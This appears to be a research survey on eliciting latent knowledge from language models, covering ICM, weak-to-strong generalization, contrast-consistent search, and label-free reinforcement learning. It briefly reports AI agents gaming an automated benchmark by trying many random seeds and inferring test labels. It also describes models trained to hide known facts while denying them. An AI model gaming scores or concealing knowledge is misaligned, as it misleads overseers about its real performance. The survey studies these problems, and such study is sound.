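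### How little it takes to match ICM

We also can't learn much about a method from its win over human labels if much simpler methods do as well. Shrivastava and colleagues list five possible reasons for ICM's success: showing the model examples of the task, reusing its predictions as new examples, starting with easy questions, removing contradictions, and maximizing mutual predictability. They then built methods that use everything except the direct search for mutual predictability.

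With labeled examples in the prompt, combining bootstrapping and consistency closed most or all of the gap to gold labels. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The model labeled 512 examples and trained on them, then the updated model labeled the next 512, and so on for three passes through the training data. This closed 62–96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels when the labeling prompts contained randomly labeled examples, and 91–99% when the model used bootstrapping and consistency.

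Starting with easy questions mattered less. In one version, Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the 64 most confident True and 64 most confident False predictions from each batch of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after several rounds it was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

Random labels worked on most of these tasks, so the models could probably already do them and needed little more than to be shown what the task was. Random labels did not help on the blog posts, but one round of bootstrapping matched gold labels there, and a plain prompt already gave the model most of its advantage over the annotators.

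The simple methods are also much faster. Bootstrapping, with up to 128 examples in the prompt, labeled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours to label 256.

Accuracy with gold labels also depends on the size of the training set. Larger sets raised it but mostly did not improve the simple methods, some of which collapsed. Labeling the data once, instead of relabeling it during training, prevented the collapse, but the larger set still did not improve the methods that start from randomly labeled examples or bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that matching fewer than 3,000 gold labels on datasets like these is "not a very high bar".

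Beating a small set of human labels doesn't necessarily show knowledge that people lack, either. When 5,000 labels generated by ICM beat 512 human labels, the reason could be that there were more of them, even if the human labels were individually better.

All of these tests used favorable conditions. The training sets contained roughly equal numbers of True and False examples, every example had an objective answer, and no other feature was more salient than the truth. Canavan and colleagues argue that evaluations on such datasets are likely to be too optimistic. For example, someone looking for malicious code would have mostly harmless code to train on. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

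### When a small model plays the annotator

The idea that a model can surpass its supervisor is older than ICM. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human annotators with a small language model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of this approach that makes no use of the weak supervisor.

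Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of zero.

Across 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% with some supervisors closer to their own size. On the human preference data used to train ChatGPT, students usually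 recovered only about 10%.

Averaging out random mistakes can't fully explain these gains. A small model tends to fail on the same kinds of examples, so a student that beats it must avoid some of its systematic errors. The largest students repeated the fewest of these errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses complementary knowledge to explain how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. If the two make mistakes independently, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88% of the questions, which leaves room to surpass both. That share falls to 70% if the student is right only where the teacher is, so combining what they know can't improve on the teacher. A model that learned from human text may share many of people's mistakes, so it could have less to add to their labels than these experiments suggest.

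*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) develops a theory that predicts how much a student model will improve on its supervisor from the student's misfit, which is how far its predictions still differ from the supervisor's labels after training. But disagreement isn't always evidence of better knowledge. A model that sorted factual claims by political leaning would also disagree with labels based on fact.

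Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. The first is that human mistakes may be much easier for GPT-4 to imitate than a small model's mistakes, because GPT-4 trained on an enormous amount of human writing but never trained to predict what a small model would say. In early experiments with artificial errors, students surpassed their supervisors by more when the errors were harder to imitate. A popular misconception, like the one about herbal remedies, is probably among the easiest errors to imitate.

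Their other concern is that people already knew the answers to most of the tasks, and the large model's training data probably included similar questions with correct answers. The model could therefore outperform its supervisor without having knowledge that people lack. To test whether this matters, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a vision model that had been pretrained on images without any labels. The vision model did significantly better than AlexNet. This suggests that weak labels can elicit an ability that was never demonstrated in a model's pretraining data, although people had still defined the categories.

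Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including a simple form of unsupervised elicitation. They used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. On chat preferences, the best method recovered only 23% of the performance gap.

A team of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then searched for better methods and reached 97% in five days. The winning method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another promising one worked on mathematics but failed on code. However, the agents could submit unlimited predictions and see each score, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds or working out individual test labels. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training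 system, accuracy improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they elicited the model's preferences poorly and that richer prompts might work better.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, combined weak labels with contrast-consistent search. The search found a direction, and the weak labels determined which end of it meant "better" and helped choose which examples to train on. Even a poor supervisor can identify the right end, which an unsupervised search can't do alone, but its labels must be right more often than not on the examples that matter, and they aren't when the error is shared.

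### A test that could decide

A convincing test would need questions that most people get wrong in the same way, correct answers that don't depend on human judgment, and a model that has learned those answers. None of the experiments described so far combines all three.

Researchers would have to report accuracy separately for questions on which people share an error, because overall accuracy can favor a model that repeats the error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions involve a shared error. Individual annotators get 10% of those right and 80% of the other 900, for a total of 73%. A human simulator that always gives the majority's answer might get all of the other 900 right and none of the 100, for a total of 90%. A model that is right 88% of the time on both kinds would score lower overall, although it is the only one that could correct people.

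Researchers would also need to check that the model knows the answers, since a failure could otherwise just mean that it doesn't. One way is to give a copy of the model a few correct labels and test it on other disputed questions. If it gets those right after so few examples, it probably already had the knowledge. The labeled examples should include questions that people answer correctly, because a model given only disputed questions could learn to give the opposite of the popular answer.

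The shared errors should be ones that people discovered after the model's training data ends. If the correction is already in the data, the model can repeat it by predicting what an informed person would write. The data must still contain enough evidence to work out the answer, or there would be nothing to elicit.

Formally verified mathematics could provide such questions, drawn from published claims that mathematicians accepted until someone formally proved them false. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a precise formal language, so its result doesn't depend on whether experts find the argument convincing. A failed attempt to verify a claim would not be enough, because the claim might be true and the proof incomplete. Researchers would also have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original. Such cases may be rare, which would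 limit how precisely researchers could measure a model's accuracy on them.

Checkable answers alone don't show that a method draws on what a model knows, as the mathematics and coding data in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* illustrate. The AI agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, the same effect that makes a majority vote beat individual annotators. For code, they sorted solutions by which model had written them, or wrote tests and ran the programs. These shortcuts scored well without using the student model's knowledge. Some also worked on the held-out test sets meant to catch overfitting, so the researchers searched for methods using only the chat data. A majority vote, at least, would fail on a test where the most frequent answer was a shared error.

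Without tests of this kind, a method's failure might go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody would have correct labels for those cases, so a poor method could appear to work until it failed catastrophically.

A single benchmark could also be too easy to tune for. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the work by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, a reader worried that developers would add some training data about human vulnerabilities, solve 90% of the benchmark and stop there. Someone replied that a 90% solution would be valuable if it held up on stress tests built by other people and didn't exploit differences between the tests and reality. Errors that people discover after a method's release would work well in such tests, because the developers could not have tuned the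 method to them.

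## Which feature is labeled when truth is not the most salient one?

Nobody has yet run the test described above, but researchers have run an easier one. They give the data a feature unrelated to truth, then check whether a method labels by that feature instead. The first such tests targeted contrast-consistent search, which uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text) rather than its answers.

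### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues started from the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to a clear question. Their method turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

The model reads both texts, and the method records its activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. The remaining difference should mostly reflect which text is true.

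The method then trains a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the probability it gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term rewards consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence and is small only if one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

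Swapping the probe's outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways, but they suggest that conjunctions could identify the groups without labels. For instance, if the probe puts two claims in opposite groups, one of them should be false, so joining them with "and" should give a false claim. The group where the probe puts the joined claim would then be the false one.

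The method averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method stayed above 82%. This suggested that the method could find correct answers inside a model even when the model's output is wrong. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' answers, so the added text may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual.

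Burns and colleagues also tested principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences within pairs vary most. It was 70.1% accurate without using the consistency term. They took this as evidence that truth is a salient feature in language models, but it also raised the possibility that their method finds whatever feature is most salient.

### Arbitrary features can satisfy the loss

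Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, whether or not it is related to truth. Suppose a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero. This probe would answer "yes" to "Can dogs fly?" without increasing the loss. For 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers has a probe with zero loss.

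A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. On any questions one likes, replace both probabilities with one minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe's answer to those questions changes, but its loss stays the same, provided the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike. (The original term did not, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.)

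The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A simple probe might be unable to express most arbitrary features, and which of the remaining features it finds depends on how prominent they are in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore made features other than truth prominent. They mainly used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

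In one experiment, each prompt had either "Banana" or "Shed" added to the end at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Principal component analysis and a standard clustering method sorted the prompts by the added word instead, as did many of the probes from contrast-consistent search, some with 100% accuracy. Whether a probe did this depended only on its random starting values.

They then replaced the two words with a character's opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random, on whether the review was positive. The probes recovered Alice's opinion but did poorly at identifying the review's actual sentiment. This doesn't show that the model represented what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a text ending with "I think it is positive" repeats a word if Alice also thought so, and the probe may have detected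 only the repetition.

A third experiment avoided this by leaving Alice's opinion of the example out of the prompt. The prompt instead showed her identifying the topics of other texts. She was correct except on companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other methods usually gave the right answer. Alice's mistakes are deliberate, so the probes that copied them followed what she would say rather than what she believes.

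Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, because the beliefs of a person the model can simulate are about as consistent as the model's own.

### Does mutual predictability help?

Wen and colleagues replied to this criticism by arguing that mutual predictability solves the problem. Their argument is a good reply to the theorems, since nearly all possible sets of answers follow no pattern and would score badly.

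This reply is weaker against the experiments. A capable model prompted with 20 reviews labeled by Alice's stated opinions should predict the next such label almost perfectly. The feature that distracts the probe is easy to recognize, which also makes it mutually predictable. ICM's consistency rule wouldn't exclude it either. If the model labels comparisons by Alice's preferences, it will give opposite labels to "A is better than B" and its reverse, as the rule requires. ICM might still not label by Alice's opinions because its search relies on the wording of the task, as it probably did with the sun poems, but only an experiment could show this.

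In the forum discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, Fabien Roger later doubted that mutual predictability is what makes ICM work. He and Shrivastava and colleagues think the version of ICM that trains a probe mostly looks for the widest gap between two groups of activations. If so, it should pick up a salient feature other than truth as easily as contrast-consistent search does.

### Distracting features in math problems and political statements

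Canavan and colleagues, including Roger, published a broader set of tests in February 2026. They gave each method a pretrained Llama 3.1 model and unlabeled examples of the target task. They also gave some methods correct labels for a much easier task, judging whether one number is larger than another.

| Method | How it labels an example |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Uses the model's answer with no examples in the prompt |
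| Random labels | Puts randomly labeled examples in the prompt |
| Bootstrapping | Puts examples in the prompt with labels the model predicted earlier |
| Contrast-consistent search | Trains a probe for consistency and confidence |
| Principal component analysis | Uses the direction in which the contrast pairs differ most |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Trains a probe on the labeled number comparisons |
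| Combined probe | Adds the loss on number comparisons to that of contrast-consistent search |
| Ensemble | Combines many random probes or principal components |

They compared these methods with random probes, and with prompts and probes that used correct labels for the target task. In every case, the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

For the first test, the researchers took pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and asked Llama 8B which was more correct. In one version, they added a claim to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the researchers instead added punctuation to one of the solutions, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed one solution's tense, most stayed within 2 points.

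Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer had the largest effect because it is the most salient of the three features, but it is also the only one that looks like evidence. The prompt doesn't include the fact that the professor is right only half the time, and someone who has to answer without working through the problem has good reason to trust a professor. So the drop could come partly from the model treating the professor as a reliable source.

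Two other tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method mostly followed political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing. When the prompt instead asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of principal components still agreed more with the political labels than with the correctness labels.

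Civil Comments contains online comments that people have rated for traits such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

The result for Civil Comments may be the clearer evidence about salience, because a small model can tell whether a comment is sexually explicit just by reading it. The model may not know whether a politician's claim about the budget is true, but it can often recognize the political leaning from the wording, so some of its preference for political leaning could come from missing knowledge.

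Canavan and colleagues infer which features are salient from the labels the methods produced, so calling a feature salient describes a failure as much as it explains it.

### Unbalanced data and questions with no factual answer

A user without labels also can't balance the training set, so Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%.

Contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis got significantly worse when all the solutions were correct, but when all the solutions were wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better. An unbalanced set should be a problem for probes like these, which use contrast pairs. If every solution is wrong, the text that calls it true is always false, and the text that calls it false is always true. Subtracting the average of each group should then remove the difference between truth and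 falsehood along with the difference in wording. This argument applies equally when every solution is correct, so it can't be the whole explanation for the results.

The methods had more trouble with the security task, which was to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. Each example was a series of ten commands that another AI model wrote, either to do an ordinary job or to download and run a harmless imitation of malware.

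The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use the training data for this task, so it couldn't be affected by the imbalance that held the other methods to 0.75 or less, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 with Llama 70B, although it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. With Llama 8B it scored 0.67, compared with 0.75 for contrast-consistent search on balanced data. The larger model may have done better because its representation of truth carries over better from one subject to another, but one experiment isn't enough to establish that.

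*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of this work, adds that scores on the security task were low even with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as length. Safe and malicious examples had similar lengths, so sorting by length doesn't separate them. Another feature, the style of a weaker model, may have made the task too easy. That model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe examples but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have scored above chance by recognizing its style.

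The last test was the one that mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions a high score, wrong ones a low score, and value judgments a score in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

relative confidence = ½ · Var(M) / [½ · Var(M) + ½ · Var(P) + ¼ · (difference in averages)²],

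where Var(M) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics. The result is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the middle and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. With Llama 70B, every method that lacked correct labels for this task stayed below 0.6, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well. If the averages are equal, a value of 0.6 means that the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the mathematical ones.

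The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search learned to separate mathematics from politics, the most obvious difference in the data. Bootstrapping labeled all the politically liberal answers as correct. Of all these results, the bootstrapping one comes closest to the worry that coherent labels reflect what some people believe. But it doesn't show a method labeling a popular belief as correct instead of the truth, because the political questions have no true answer.

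### Can ensembles or easy labels fix this?

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. The first combines many probes. In one version, they added probes to the ensemble one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the current majority on more than half of the examples. This can reduce random errors, but if most of the probes partly follow the professor's answer, combining them strengthens its influence.

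Another version weights each probe by its score on the number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one at chance, so the ensemble's performance depends on whether the probes that do well on number comparisons also do well on the target task.

The second remedy is to mix easy labels into the training of a single probe. Number comparisons can give only limited help with LIAR because they have no political leaning. A probe can add together one direction that sorts the number comparisons correctly and another that separates left-wing from right-wing statements. The political direction does little harm to performance on the number comparisons, so training on the easy labels does little to remove it. Easy examples that included political statements of known accuracy might work better. However, in preliminary experiments on GSM8K, Canavan and colleagues added other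 easy datasets and got results similar to those from number comparisons alone.

Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that followed the facts more than the politics on LIAR, but they still followed toxicity on Civil Comments. Bootstrapping had the opposite pattern. Someone without correct labels could not tell which to use.

Canavan and colleagues also tried an earlier remedy from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). This method groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts each group's averages, which should remove whatever distinguishes the groups. The method made little difference when the prompt included a professor's answer.

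### How far the results apply to ICM

Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM because it takes less compute. Qiu and colleagues give this substitution some theoretical support by treating both methods as ways of making a model's labels more coherent. But the evidence that the two are about equally accurate comes from datasets where no other feature was more salient than the truth, so they could still differ when a professor's answer is in the prompt. Running ICM on the new datasets would settle this, if researchers can get it to work reliably.

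They also did not test fine-tuning, which produced many of the main results for ICM. Training on thousands of examples might weaken a distracting feature or reinforce it. All the tests with distracting features used Llama 8B. A larger model might follow the prompt more closely, but it might also recognize political leaning better.

The tests gave the unsupervised probes two advantages that a user without labels could not give them. The researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each probe meant "true", and they chose the layer of the model where contrast-consistent search worked best on the original mathematics problems.

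### Models that give wrong answers for Bob

In all of these tests, a method could fail either because it followed the wrong feature or because the model didn't know the answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated these two causes by training models to give correct answers when the prompt mentions Alice and systematically wrong ones when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 of these models by training each of eight pretrained models separately on each of 12 tasks.

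When the prompt mentioned Bob, a probe trained on correct labels could still read the correct answer from the activations almost as well as when the prompt mentioned Alice. The correct answer was easiest to find in the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes read the answer the model was about to give instead.

The main test trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and applied them to Bob's hardest ones. A score of 0% means a probe did no better than one trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and 100% means it matched one trained on correct answers for Alice. The best probe trained with labels scored 75%. Contrast-consistent search and a method based on principal components each scored 54%.

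An unsupervised method can also train on hard questions, so Mallen and colleagues trained these two on all the questions, including Bob's. Contrast-consistent search fell to 15% and the other method to 36%, although the wider training set should have been an advantage. This may be because the full dataset contains more features that clearly separate the examples, such as the name in the prompt. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods do not benefit directly from being unsupervised. They benefit from finding directions that seldom switch to Bob's answers when his name appears.

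The wording of the prompts mattered too. When Mallen and colleagues varied the style of the questions for one model, Mistral 7B, both methods trained on all the data fell slightly below 0%. When they also ended every prompt by asking whether the statement was factually correct, contrast-consistent search recovered 39% of the gap and the other method 67%. Asking directly for the truth can apparently make it more salient, although the same kind of request didn't prevent the failures on LIAR.

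These models are a better test than Farquhar's of whether a method can separate a model's knowledge from what a described person would say. But Bob's errors came from a short round of fine-tuning and follow simple rules, so they may be much easier to separate from the truth than a popular misconception would be.

Later work has studied models that conceal what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which often led it to reveal the secret. These techniques separate a model's knowledge from its own denials, which is a different problem from separating that knowledge from another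 person's beliefs. The researchers could also check each guess because they had chosen the secret.

### Why these failures go unnoticed

Without correct labels, researchers can't directly measure a 10-point drop in accuracy. They have only the labels the method produces and its own performance measures, such as loss or confidence, and both can look fine when the method has failed. For example, a probe that sorts reviews by whether the word "Banana" appears can have almost no loss, and confidence was high when bootstrapping was used on political values.

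Agreement between methods is not a much better check. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies would predict if their errors were independent. Both methods can pick out the same prominent feature instead of truth, even though they are based on different ideas.

Testing a method on a benchmark beforehand helps only if the benchmark contains the same distractions as the real task. Even the choice of prompt can depend on labels. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues made probes on Chinchilla more accurate by adding an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, but they needed the answers to know that this prompt was better. The effect was less systematic in other models.

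Some failures can be detected without correct labels. Researchers could label the same problems twice, changing only which answer the professor gives. If a label changes, it is wrong in one of the two versions. If a fraction f of the labels change, the average accuracy over both versions is therefore at most 1 − f/2, or 85% when 30% change. Researchers could also label one dataset for both political leaning and factual correctness. If the two sets of labels are nearly identical, at least one set is probably wrong, unless leaning and correctness really are closely correlated in that dataset.

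Mallen and colleagues tested another kind of warning by recording how probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then flagging examples where the pattern of responses was unusual. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. It needs examples on which people already trust the model, and it could also flag questions only because they are harder than those examples.

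None of these checks works well for a belief that most people share. If the model follows popular opinion about herbal remedies, the prompt contains no sentence to remove, because the opinion comes from the model's training data. The model may also process these claims the same way it processes easy ones that people judge correctly, so they would not look unusual.

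## Can training on its own labels teach a model a concept it never learned?

A clearer prompt or cleaner data can help only if the model already has the concept. If it didn't learn the concept in pretraining, the remaining option is to try to teach it by training the model on its own labels. Higher accuracy afterward wouldn't be enough to show that the model had learned the concept.

### Reliability and new ability

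Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. Training that raises this to 90% makes the model more reliable, whereas training that raises a success rate from zero gives it a new ability. To distinguish the two, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

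1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

At 5% per attempt, this is 40% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100.

The table shows an invented model on a test of ten problems, before training and after two different kinds of training.

| Model | Problems it can solve | Success rate on those problems | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| More reliable | 6 | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| More able | 10 | 30% | 30% | 100% |

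Both kinds of training improve accuracy on a single attempt. The more reliable model improves more, even though it can no longer solve two problems it could solve before. The more able model can now solve two problems it couldn't before, but only pass@100 shows this.

To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n attempts per problem (n ≥ k) and count the number of correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

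Failing many times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since even random text would eventually contain a solution. A "new" ability therefore means one that the model almost never showed in a practical number of attempts. Counting attempts this way doesn't work for True-or-False labels, because ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems, whose answers are harder to guess.

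### What training on correct answers adds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A program checks each of the model's attempts against the correct answer or a set of tests, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. This gives the model more information than its own labels would, so if it adds no new abilities, training without correct answers seems unlikely to add any.

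They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B for 450 steps on difficult mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. They also tested it on MATH500, a separate set.

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| Omni-MATH, test | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500 | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

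After training, the model was much more accurate on a single attempt but solved slightly fewer problems when given 256 attempts. In a similar comparison on 30 competition problems, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among those 23.

The pretrained model could have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning.

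It is less certain that training reduces coverage than that it fails to increase it. After shorter training with six algorithms, three of the resulting models exceeded the pretrained model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems by at most 0.6 points. In one sample of programming problems, the trained model solved a problem that its starting model had missed.

The training algorithm helps explain the result, because it compares several attempts at the same problem and favors those with above-average rewards. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have at least one success only 0.08% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning provide no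 reward to learn from.

Yue and colleagues found that pass@k increased when a smaller model trained on solutions written by a stronger one. Those solutions contained reasoning that the smaller model rarely or never produced, so it could learn something new from them.

A later test agrees with their main finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts. But much longer training brought further improvement, which the paper attributes partly to modest gains in reasoning.

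### Cases where reinforcement learning went further

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 100 test puzzles from one family, with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 other puzzles from that family, it solved all 100. Since all 12,800 original attempts failed, its success rate before training was probably below 1 in 4,000. It's hard to explain an improvement from there to 100% as the model becoming more reliable at something it could already do.

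Tools can also change the result. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that could look up information over several rounds. The trained model's lead over the original model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Most of the improvement came from how the model used retrieved information, and training produced it by favoring strategies the original model already had. The new ability seems to have come from combining familiar steps over several rounds.

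In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics and programming heavily, which could explain why Yue and colleagues found no gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the debate as unsettled.

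These exceptions offer limited support for unsupervised elicitation because their rewards depended on whether the model had succeeded. A checker with the correct answer can reward one attempt among thousands that succeeds by luck, while a majority vote over the same attempts would reject it.

### Rewarding confidence or the most frequent answer

Label-free reinforcement learning replaces the checker with a reward computed from the model's own output. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which rewards confidence. At each step of an answer, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. With a vocabulary V and probabilities p, this is

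−(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log(|V| · pⱼ).

Self-certainty is the average of the step scores over the whole answer. With four possible tokens, a step scores 0 if each token has a probability of 25%, and about 2.1 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. Intuitor generates seven solutions to each problem and makes the solutions with higher self-certainty more likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with correct answers and, separately, with its most frequent answer to each problem treated as correct.

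| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most frequent answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

On mathematics, training with either label-free reward worked nearly as well as training with correct answers. Training on mathematics with self-certainty also improved programming, though the problems probably taught the model little about code. When Zhao and colleagues trained another version on programming problems, it first learned to produce valid programs and then began to reason before writing them. These gains look like better use of existing skills, but they measured accuracy on only one attempt per problem, which can't show whether the model also learned new skills.

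A model can score very low before training even if it already has the skill being tested. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K when trained with self-certainty as its reward. Before training, it had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports similarly large gains for models that initially scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

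Agarwal and colleagues proposed a related approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). Entropy measures uncertainty, and is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. According to *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025), one of their three methods reduces entropy while the model answers, without changing its parameters. It let a 32-billion-parameter model match or exceed commercial models such as GPT-4o on a difficult scientific programming benchmark. Since the parameters stayed the same and the method used no labels, the model must already have had the skill.

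### Why the gains don't last

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards of this kind strengthen preferences the model already has. The mathematics is simplest for majority voting. If training runs until it has made full use of one round's votes, the odds of the majority answer change by

new odds = old odds × exp(1/β),

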